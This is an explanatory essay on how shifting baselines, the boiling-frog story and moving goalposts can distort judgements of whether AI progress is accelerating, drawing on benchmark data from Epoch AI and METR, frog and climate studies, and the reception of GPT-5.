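# The boiling-frog effect, shifting baselines and moving goalposts in judging AI acceleration

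## What it means to judge whether AI is accelerating

The boiling frog, the shifting baseline and the moving goalpost are popular names for ways of misjudging gradual change. In the fable, a frog sits in slowly heating water and never jumps out, because no moment feels much different from the last. A baseline is the past state against which an observer judges whether the present is unusual. When the baseline shifts with the thing being judged, a large accumulated change looks small. Moving the goalposts means changing a criterion after the outcome is known, which avoids the conclusion the old criterion would have required. All three come up in arguments about whether progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is speeding up, and whether people who follow it every day are well placed to tell.

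Much of the interest in whether AI is accelerating comes from the prospect of a takeoff, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme form in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes how such a feedback loop would run in software. AI systems improve the algorithms and data used in training, the next systems are more capable, and those systems improve the algorithms and data further.

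Diminishing returns work against acceleration, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds two bottlenecks: a fixed stock of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation can take months. The loop speeds up only if doubling research effort more than doubles output. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Because that range includes values above and below one, Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone could sustain an acceleration at about even.

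### Level, rate and acceleration

A claim that AI is accelerating is about whether AI systems are improving faster than before, not how capable they are or how fast they are improving. The table shows these three quantities separately, using invented scores for the best AI system at the end of each year.

| Year | Level (score) | Rate (points gained that year) | Acceleration (change in the rate) |
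|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 110 | 10 | – |
| 3 | 120 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 130 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 150 | 20 | +10 |
| 6 | 170 | 20 | 0 |

In year 4 the best system is stronger than any before it, but progress has not accelerated. A startling new feat is evidence about the level of capability, and people often mistake it for acceleration even though steady progress produces such feats too. Progress accelerates in year 5. In year 6 it continues at twice its old pace but no longer gains speed, so an observer who compares it only with year 5 will find it ordinary. Davidson and colleagues define accelerating progress as each increment of capability arriving sooner than the last, and they allow for a case like year 6 by noting that replacing human researchers with AI could make progress much faster once, without any further acceleration. If the score in year 6 had been 160 instead of 170,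 year 5 would look like a single jump rather than the start of a new rate, and nobody could have known which it was at the end of year 5.

Whether AI progress counts as accelerating also depends on the unit. Suppose the longest task an AI system can manage grows from one hour to two, then four, then eight, at equal intervals. Each gain is bigger than the last in hours, but the doubling time stays the same. Two people can therefore disagree about the same curve because they picked different units. Researchers usually count this kind of growth in doublings, so acceleration means a shorter doubling time.

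Totals can also mislead because their growth can speed up even when that of their parts does not. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of revenue increases, even if each company keeps growing at the same rate.

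### The instruments

Most evidence about AI capability starts from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. A benchmark can distinguish between models only while they score somewhere in the middle. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that models of different ability can all score zero on a hard benchmark or 100% on an easy one. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer shows progress, and models now improve so fast that this tends to happen soon.

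The research organisation Epoch AI produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round the problem. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number per model, using a technique from educational testing that compares pupils who sat different exams. In simplified form, the method assumes

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once.

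The formula also shows why steady gains in capability look like a slowdown to anyone watching only a benchmark that is close to saturation. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Raising its capability by two units brings the score to 88%, and two more units bring it to 98%. Another two add less than two percentage points.

Ho and colleagues proposed the method partly to warn of acceleration. In simulations with artificial data, they could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But the simulations assumed one clean break in the trend, and the researchers acknowledge that a real acceleration might be more gradual. They also say that reducing a model to one number oversimplifies it, and developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks. The size of a "unit" of capability depends on the assumed shape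 of the curve, so the index ranks two models more reliably than it measures the gap between them.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve that predicts success from task length, and finds the length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

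The two hours in a two-hour time horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who knows it well.

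The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained, clearly specified and can be scored automatically. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this makes the models look more capable than they are. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles far shorter pieces of real work than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's figure at 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This is a serious objection to using the time horizon to measure AI's usefulness at work, but a weaker objection to the claim that AI is accelerating, because Naam compares the growth with a forecast rather than with earlier growth.

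METR had warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had too few long tasks. In November 2026 it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

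Both the ECI and the time horizon measure what models can do. Neither directly measures how much of the work of building the next model is already done by AI, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside the companies can. Anthropic's measure is the R&D Automation Index, which is based on a scale devised by Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, at which AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

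The index should be read with caution for two reasons. First, Claude did the rating. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude evaluator assign the levels. Second, the index measures a share of work, which can rise steeply while progress barely speeds up if the work left to people delays everything else. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* that human review of code is one such bottleneck at Anthropic.

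In November 2026, METR published an outside assessment of the rate itself, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after its researchers had spent about eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with wide uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the narrower benchmark result behind this estimate, that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In informal polls, employees using the newest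 internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave those answers little weight, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

This claim is about acceleration in the proper sense, and it rests on better access than outsiders had before. Outsiders cannot check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also report METR's warning that the speed-up may not extend to messier work that is hard to grade.

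The result also depends on models the public has never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building its own successor), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's public models alone would be consistent with progress that jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

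### Three ways a judgement can drift

Good instruments do not guarantee a good judgement, because the person using them can go wrong in at least three ways.

People sometimes do not notice that AI has improved. Someone who asks a chatbot only for film recommendations gets much the same answers from this year's model as from last year's. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argues that many people missed the improvement in 2025 because the largest gains came in coding agents, which most people, including journalists and policymakers, never used.

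Sometimes people notice each change and forget where they started. A programmer in December 2025 tries the newest model, finds it slightly better than October's, and does not remember that the best model in December 2024 could only complete tasks a quarter as long.

Sometimes people remember the past accurately but change the criterion. For example, a critic might say that AI will have taken off when it can run a research project unaided, then, once it does, say that it must win a Nobel Prize. This is closely related to the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

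Underestimating compound growth is a separate error. A person can see every gain, remember the starting point and keep the criterion fixed, and still expect a quantity that keeps doubling to grow in a straight line.

A remedy for one kind of drift may not fix the others. People who do not notice the change need better observation, through harder tests and the kind of outside access to unreleased models that METR had. That does little for the programmer, who tries every release and lacks only a dated record of what earlier ones could do. The critic already has that record and may accept every figure in it. She needs to have written down her criterion before she knew the result, but a written criterion does not help someone who never looks at the evidence.

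Drift can also make progress look faster than it is. An observer may, without saying so, start to require less before calling something a takeoff, or may measure from an unusually slow period. Infobae notes that METR raised the second possibility about its own estimate. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been abnormally low, in which case part of the doubling comes from the choice of starting point. A dated record lets other people repeat the comparison from a different year, though they still have to choose the year.

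## The boiling frog and the shifting baseline: evidence from outside AI

The boiling-frog story can be tested, and physiologists were testing it by the 1860s. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated frogs in water during experiments on the location of the soul. A frog whose brain he had removed stayed where it was, while an intact frog began trying to escape when the water reached 25 °C. But Goltz raised the temperature by almost 4 °C a minute, which is too fast to count as gradual.

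Three years later Heinzmann, a medical student at Jena, asked whether heat could rise so slowly that a frog would die without trying to get away. *Ueber die Wirkung sehr allmäliger Aenderungen thermischer Reize auf die Empfindungsnerven*, a study of how nerves respond to very gradual changes of temperature, describes the experiments. The heat came from a gas flame the size of a lentil. In the clearest trial, an intact frog sat in a glass basin lined with moss, free to jump, behind a cardboard wall that kept out light and disturbance. The water warmed from about 23 °C to 39 °C over 95 minutes. The frog never moved, and at the end its body was rigid from the heat.

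Heinzmann's trials show that some frogs can sit through slow, fatal heating in a silent room, but not that frogs usually do. He described only a selection of his trials, and wrote that very many of those with intact frogs failed because a falling object or a slammed door was enough to make the animal move. Every trial failed once the heating passed a certain speed. He also thought that the frogs sank into something like sleep at a certain temperature, as a person does when freezing to death, so a frog that stayed may have been unable to leave.

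Carl Fratscher reported two similar cases in 1875, with even slower heating. In 1888 the American biologist William Sedgwick reviewed the conflicting experiments and attributed the disagreement to different heating rates.

Modern biologists mostly reject the story. The zoologist Victor Hutchison called it entirely incorrect, because frogs heated by about 1 °C a minute grow more and more active and jump out if they can. That rate is still several times faster than Heinzmann's. *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits* (Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho, 2020) describes a closer test, which warmed young bullfrogs in a dry metal container with a half-open lid by between 0.17 and 0.87 °C a minute. The slowest rate was about the same as Heinzmann's. All 15 fully hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, and the heating rate made no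 discernible difference. But they left late, as similar frogs lost the ability to turn themselves over at 36.8 °C.

Of 15 severely dehydrated frogs, eight stayed in the container and died, although frogs in that state can still move. Guevara-Molina and colleagues suggest that such frogs may stop perceiving danger, or that staying in a shelter may make sense for a dehydrated animal. In either case, the frogs stayed because of dehydration rather than slow heating.

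Very slow heating might sometimes work, possibly because of how nerve cells sense heat. UC Santa Barbara's *Adapting to the Heat* describes TRPA1, a protein that senses heat in these cells. Fast warming switches it on strongly, but during slow warming the processes that turn it on and off cancel each other out. The researchers speculate that frogs may have something similar.

As usually told, then, the fable is false of healthy frogs, except possibly when the heating is very slow and the room is very quiet. Even if it were true, it would tell us little about how people judge AI. The frog would fail to feel the heat. People who misjudge gradual change can usually perceive the present well, but they compare it with the wrong baseline.

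### Shifting baseline syndrome

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly gave this human version a name in a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal, so the profession can lose track of how many fish there once were even if every scientist remembers accurately.

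Later researchers extended the idea to individuals. Whitehead and Hare (2025), in *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, distinguish generational amnesia from personal amnesia. In generational amnesia, younger and older people perceive ecological change differently. In personal amnesia, one person's perception of change does not match what actually changed. For example, a 25-year-old fisher who never saw the large catches of the 1980s has generational amnesia, while a 60-year-old who made those catches but remembers them as not much bigger than today's has personal amnesia.

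Whitehead and Hare also describe an official body adopting a shifted baseline. In 2012 the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee set restoration objectives for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, using data from the previous ten years. Historical records show vast ecological changes there since the early nineteenth century, so the committee was using an already impoverished sea as its target for restoration.

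It is harder to establish how common such shifts are. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, gathered 73 case studies from 30 countries that compared what people of different ages, or with different years of experience, regarded as normal or thought had changed. The studies contained 77 measures of things such as fish catches, rainfall, wildlife and water quality. Thirteen gave unclear or conflicting results. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the other 64 (86%), compared with about half expected by chance.

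Some of the differences between age groups were large. In an Alaskan study, younger generations were over 70% less likely than older ones to think that water had become dirtier and scarcer. In Italy, the youngest fishers counted over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did. Other studies found almost no difference.

The 86% is a share of measures, though, and does not show how large the effect is. The studies differed too much for Soga and Gaston to pool their results, so they used vote counting. Each measure counts once, for whichever age group held the higher baseline, regardless of the size or statistical significance of the difference or the quality of the study. The studies scored an average of 2 out of 5 for quality, which Soga and Gaston class as a moderate risk of bias, and half did not check for any other factor, such as gender, that might explain the result. The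 evidence is most one-sided for depleted natural resources, mainly fish, at 22 of 23 measures. Researchers in that field often set out to find an age difference, and Soga and Gaston suspect that some who found none did not publish their results.

Older people may also remember the past as richer than it was. Most of the studies lacked the historical measurements needed to detect such memory illusions. Soga and Gaston doubt that illusions had much influence, because almost all the studies took place where the environment was deteriorating. This is a reasonable argument that older people did not imagine the decline, but they may still have exaggerated it.

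The review's most important limit here is that every study compared people of different ages at a single point in time, and none followed the same people for years to see whether their idea of normal changed. The review is decent evidence that generations differ, but it provides very little evidence about whether one person's baseline drifts, which is what matters if the people judging AI are largely the same from one year to the next.

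### Two billion tweets about the weather

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, looked for a baseline that shifts within a few years, too quickly for generational turnover to be the cause. They used all 2.18 billion tweets with a known location in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, posted by 12.8 million users. They identified tweets about the weather with a list of weather words and checked the sorting by hand on 6,000 tweets. They measured how remarkable people found a week's temperature by counting the weather tweets in their county that week.

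Since the 1980s, some counties have become much warmer at a given time of year, while others have hardly warmed. This allowed the researchers to compare places with the same temperature difference from their 1981–1990 average, some where that difference was new and others where it had recurred for years. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties.

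People commented less on unusual weather as it recurred. In the coldest part of the data, an unusually cold week drew extra comment at first, but not once a county had had such cold for more than five years in a row. The extra comment on hot, humid weeks faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise, and the effect was smaller and much more uncertain when the researchers included drier places.

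From these results Moore and colleagues worked out which past years people seem to use as their standard. In simplified form,

baseline this year = w₂T₂ + w₃T₃ + … + w₈T₈,

where T₂ is the temperature two years ago, T₃ the temperature three years ago, and so on, and the weights w add up to one. The years from two to four back matter most. Anything more than eight years old drops out.

A baseline like this can hide a very large change. Suppose temperatures rise by 0.05 °C a year and people compare each year with the one four years before. Every year will seem 0.2 °C too warm to them, even after a century, when the climate is 5 °C warmer. Moore and colleagues calculated the effect using 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions future. The warming by 2100 is very large relative to the 1981–2010 average, but relative to the moving baseline it stays barely above zero throughout the century.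 In an average simulation, 26% of years seem cooler than expected.

### Normalization or adaptation

People might stop commenting on extreme temperatures because they have adapted, for example by buying air conditioners or warmer coats, so that the weather no longer bothers them. They might instead have normalized the weather, meaning that it bothers them as much as ever but no longer surprises them. Both would produce the same fall in weather tweets, so we can't tell which happened by counting tweets.

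Moore and colleagues therefore needed a separate measure of whether the weather still affected people. They used the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather, which two standard word-scoring tools rated as positive or negative. Cold spells and humid heat still went with more negative tweets after five to ten years of repetition, long after people had stopped remarking on them. If people had adapted, the mood of these tweets should have stopped worsening in extreme temperatures at about the time the remarks stopped. The researchers concluded that people's expectations had changed without reducing the harm.

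This is the best evidence in the study for anything like a boiling-frog effect, because it shows surprise fading while the harm continues in the same population. But it supports a narrower claim than the fable does. Mood is only one of the ways weather affects people, and they may have adapted in others, such as health or productivity. The study also covers only ordinary temperatures. Moore and colleagues expect that more dramatic and damaging events, such as storms, floods and wildfires, may be harder to get used to.

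Researchers also can't tell from tweets what people believe. Someone may stop posting about hot Septembers because her friends have heard it before, and still know that Septembers used to be cooler. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* notes that the study leaves open whether fading surprise changes anyone's view of climate change, which also depends on politics and on what people think scientists agree about. In what they call an initial result, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change across counties was related to how unusual recent temperatures were against the moving baseline, even after allowing for total warming since the 1980s. To find out how large people think a trend is, researchers have to ask them, as Liu and colleagues did in experiments with records of a lake freezing.

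### Normalization of deviance

Writers on technological risk often use a similar phrase, "normalization of deviance", for something else. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined it in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The morning was unusually cold, and a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and the design assumed that hot gas would never damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found such damage, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and the flights continued. More flights damaged the rings without causing a disaster, and NASA and its contractor gradually came to treat the damage as normal, although the original design had ruled it out.

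Vaughan described people relaxing a safety rule because no harm had followed yet. Forgetting played little part, since the engineers had documented the damage flight by flight and could have said exactly how the shuttle differed from its design. They drew too much comfort from the safe landings. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th, after 24 safe returns. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38%.

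In Moore and colleagues' data, by contrast, the harm was present all along and people kept feeling it, but their idea of usual weather changed. The shuttle engineers changed their idea of acceptable risk. Someone could make the engineers' mistake with AI, for instance by deciding that a worrying behaviour in a model is tolerable because it has caused no harm so far. But that would be a mistake about danger, which a person can make while knowing precisely how fast AI is improving.

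### How much carries over to AI

Pauly's mechanism depends on new people replacing old ones, and there has been little time for that in AI. Most people now arguing about its progress were adults when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and have used the early systems. The mechanism could still work through careers, as it did among Pauly's scientists. Someone who took a first job in AI in 2025 may think of that year's coding agents as the natural starting point. This is plausible, and Soga and Gaston included studies that measured experience instead of age, but a survey of fishers cannot show how strong the effect would be among software engineers.

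Nearly all the research on shifting baselines concerns things getting worse, whereas AI is improving. People come to expect fewer fish as stocks fall, but a shifting baseline for AI would mean that they expect more of it as it improves. Soga and Gaston accept that baselines can move upward like this, but they found few signs of it and could not tell whether such shifts are rare or have hardly been studied.

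The weather study is a better guide because it involves neither a new generation nor a steady decline. People there got used to both warmth and cold within a few years. But its figure of two to eight years can't apply to AI. For the programmer described earlier, the best model can complete tasks four times as long as a year before. At that rate, the improvement would be sixteenfold against a two-year-old baseline, which anyone who used both models would notice, but only about 40% against a three-month-old one, which is easy to dismiss. If people who follow AI closely do normalize its progress, they must update their baseline much faster than people do for weather.

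Noise also obscures the trend in weather, but not in AI. A cold winter can follow several warm ones, whereas the best available model seldom gets worse. AI progress arrives in named, dated releases, so it may be more like a series of storms than a slow rise in average temperature. By Moore and colleagues' reasoning, that should make AI progress harder to overlook.

AI has excellent records, but people may not use them when they judge its progress. Temperature is well recorded too, and the people tweeting about it still judged it by the last few years. The Dogger Bank also had historical records, but the committee set its objectives from the latest decade. Unlike the average Twitter user, many people who follow AI do look at long-run charts. But those charts are harder to extend than temperature records, because a benchmark from 2020 is probably saturated, whereas a thermometer from 1980 still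 works.

Popular Science reports that Frances Moore, the lead author of the weather study, hopes longer historical context will help people judge their own experience. Soga and Gaston are less hopeful, noting that information about past environments often has a limited and short-lived effect.

The test that separated normalization from adaptation is the hardest part to apply to AI, because it relied on a harm that people kept feeling, and much of the change in AI is welcome. A translator who no longer mentions the software that writes half her first drafts may have lost sight of how much it has improved, or she may have reorganised her working day around it and know exactly how much. To tell which, a researcher would need a second measure besides how much people talk about AI, such as the translator's own estimate of the software's improvement over two years, compared with its measured improvement.

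A moving baseline also hides total change better than it hides acceleration. In the warming example, each year seemed 0.2 °C too warm only because the rate of warming was constant. If the rate doubles to 0.1 °C a year, the gap widens over the next four years until each year seems 0.4 °C too warm, and an attentive person could notice it widening. Then the gap stops widening and the faster warming starts to look ordinary, like year 6 in the earlier table of invented scores. An observer can notice the acceleration only until the baseline catches up, so someone who compares each AI model with the best one of three months ago would have about three months.

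## How small AI gains become the new normal

The arithmetic of the warming example applies to AI as well. Let x(t) be the capability of the best AI system at time t, in years, and suppose that an observer compares it with the best system of m years earlier. The gap she perceives is

G(t) = x(t) − x(t − m).

If capability rises steadily by g points a year, then x(t) = gt and the gap is always g × m, whether AI systems can barely add two numbers or can outperform every expert.

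If progress accelerates steadily, then x(t) = gt + ½at², where a is the amount by which the yearly gain grows each year. The gap becomes

G(t) = gm + amt − ½am²,

which widens by a × m every year. In the warming example the gap stopped widening once the baseline caught up, because the rate changed only once. Under steady acceleration it never stops. A short memory makes the acceleration fainter, because someone who looks back three months sees the gap widen only a quarter as fast as someone who looks back a year.

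She can still lose sight of the acceleration by getting used to the size of the gap. Suppose she asks only whether AI has improved more than usual, and treats the gap from k years ago as usual. Under steady acceleration, the current gap is always larger by a × m × k. Because AI exceeds her expectations by the same amount every year, she may come to think that being surprised by it is normal.

### The bend in the ECI

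Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives real rates for this calculation. A trend line through the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025 fits best with a bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

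An observer who looks back one year would have seen a gap of 8.3 points until April 2024. The gap would then have widened over twelve months to 15.5 points in April 2025 and stayed there. If she also compared each gap with the one a year before, she would have found no difference between them by April 2026, although progress was still almost twice as fast as before the bend. If she looked back only three months, she would have seen the gap grow from 2.1 points to 3.9 by July 2024. A change of 1.8 points is hard to notice when the 90% interval around a leading model's score is often about five points wide.

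The bend is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the bent line did better than a straight one 80 to 90% of the time, depending on the criterion.

The near-doubling also depends on the index's units, which *General capability*, a forum post, compares to IQ points. METR's time horizon uses different units, and Epoch AI found that its growth also sped up, by about 40% from October 2024. This supports the finding of acceleration, but less strongly than if the two measures were independent, because both rely on the kinds of task that AI companies train their models to do.

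Epoch AI returned to the question in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitting eight types of curve to the early part of four datasets and checking how well each predicted the later part. Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks had sped up. The best fit for these three was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

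The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI also warns that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. People who use AI for other things may have seen no acceleration because there was less of it in those areas.

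### A jump that later looks like a slowdown

In September 2026 Epoch AI updated its two trend lines for the ECI. The record score has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The line for non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year, which is lower than the 8.3 above because it starts with GPT-4 and sorts models by type instead of date. The reasoning line started about 4.7 points above the other in September 2024, so scores jumped and then rose faster.

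With a moving baseline, the 4.7-point jump enters the perceived gap at once, stays there for m years and then drops out. To someone who looks back a year, progress seems to slow in September 2025, when the first reasoning models enter her baseline, even if the underlying rate has not changed.

Epoch AI's scores for the leading models roughly follow this pattern. The table compares the best model at the end of each June with the best models from three months and a year earlier, and with GPT-4.

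| End of June | Best model | ECI | Gain since GPT-4 | Gain over a year | Gain over three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 21.3 | 17.5 | 2.9 |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 36.3 | 15.0 | 3.9 |

The total gain since GPT-4 was more than nine times as large in June 2026 as in June 2024. The yearly gain rose sharply and then fell slightly, while the three-month gain hardly changed. Companies release models irregularly, so choosing other dates gives different figures. But the gain in each quarter from mid-2024 to mid-2026 was between 2.0 and 6.6 points, with no upward trend, so a person who looked back three months was unlikely to notice more than small, steady gains.

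Judging by these ECI scores for public models, it was correct to say in mid-2026 that AI progress was not speeding up. People often confuse this with the claim that AI was improving at its usual pace, which was correct only if "usual" meant the past two years. METR's later finding about Anthropic depends on unreleased models, so it does not contradict the first claim.

### The disappointment over GPT-5

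OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, and many people who followed AI found it disappointing. A contributor to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, wrote that by delivering an iterative update instead of a revolutionary one, OpenAI had lengthened many people's timelines, meaning their forecasts of when AI will match people at most intellectual work. According to the summary of *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, public perception and media coverage suggested that AI was slowing down, while its abilities were advancing rapidly, particularly in reasoning and research.

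Epoch AI compared GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 with GPT-4's gain over GPT-3 and judged both consistent with the long-term trend. GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times as long as GPT-3's. But GPT-4 also took longer to arrive than GPT-5 did, coming about 34 months after GPT-3. The horizon doubled about every six and a half months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about every six months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so by this measure progress was no slower in the period leading to GPT-5, the model that disappointed people.

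The difference in reception is probably largely due to what people had used in the meantime. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024 and the reasoning model o3 in April 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 50% time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 121 for o3 and 214 for GPT-5. The next table uses those figures and Epoch AI's ECI scores to show how much better GPT-5 looks when compared with different earlier models.

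| Model used for comparison | Months before GPT-5 | ECI points gained | Time horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29 | 23.8 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 21.2 | about 40 |
| o3 | 4 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Someone who had last tried GPT-4o would have found that GPT-5 could complete tasks about 40 times as long. A subscriber who had used o3 since April would have found GPT-5 somewhat better. Both would have judged GPT-5 accurately, but only the first comparison shows how much AI had improved since the previous summer.

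### Why the gain is 25-fold in one source and 61-fold in another

Epoch AI's ratio of 25 and the table's 61 both compare GPT-5 with GPT-4. Epoch AI used METR's original horizon estimates of 138 minutes for GPT-5 and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4. In January 2026 METR published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. It also changed the software that runs the tests. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which more than doubled the ratio. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and relatively little to the new software.

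GPT-5's gain looks smaller than GPT-4's in the original data but more than twice as large in the revised data. METR did not re-test GPT-3, but Epoch AI's 36-fold ratio implies that its horizon was about nine seconds. With the revised figure for GPT-4, the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 becomes about 23-fold rather than 36-fold. Mixing old and new estimates this way is rough, although METR does the same in its own long-run trend.

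METR later found an error that had exaggerated the growth in models' time horizons. It explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that a penalty in the statistical method made every fitted curve too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. The correction, on 3 March 2026, reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. If GPT-5 lost the full 20% and GPT-4 did not change, the ratio of their horizons would fall from 61 to 49.

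Even the corrected values are rough. METR's January interval ran from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks, so it used estimates for the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. In a METR (2026) post on the measure's limitations, one of the measure's main authors writes that many people overstate its precision.

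*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the measure shows a trend over several years but that noise hides it over shorter periods. It notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously better, and that those for o3 and GPT-5 also overlap. This objection is partly right. METR's intervals account for how the results might change with a completely different set of tasks. But the models in each pair attempted largely the same tasks, so the data can rank them more reliably than the overlap suggests. The size of the gap between them is much less certain, and an observer with a four-month baseline needs to know that size.

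### The case that people were right to be disappointed

A subscriber deciding whether GPT-5 is worth having should compare it with o3, because she would otherwise use o3. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 would credit it with gains already made by GPT-4o, o1 and o3. On this view, the people who called GPT-5 a modest improvement chose the right baseline for their question, and Epoch AI asked a different one.

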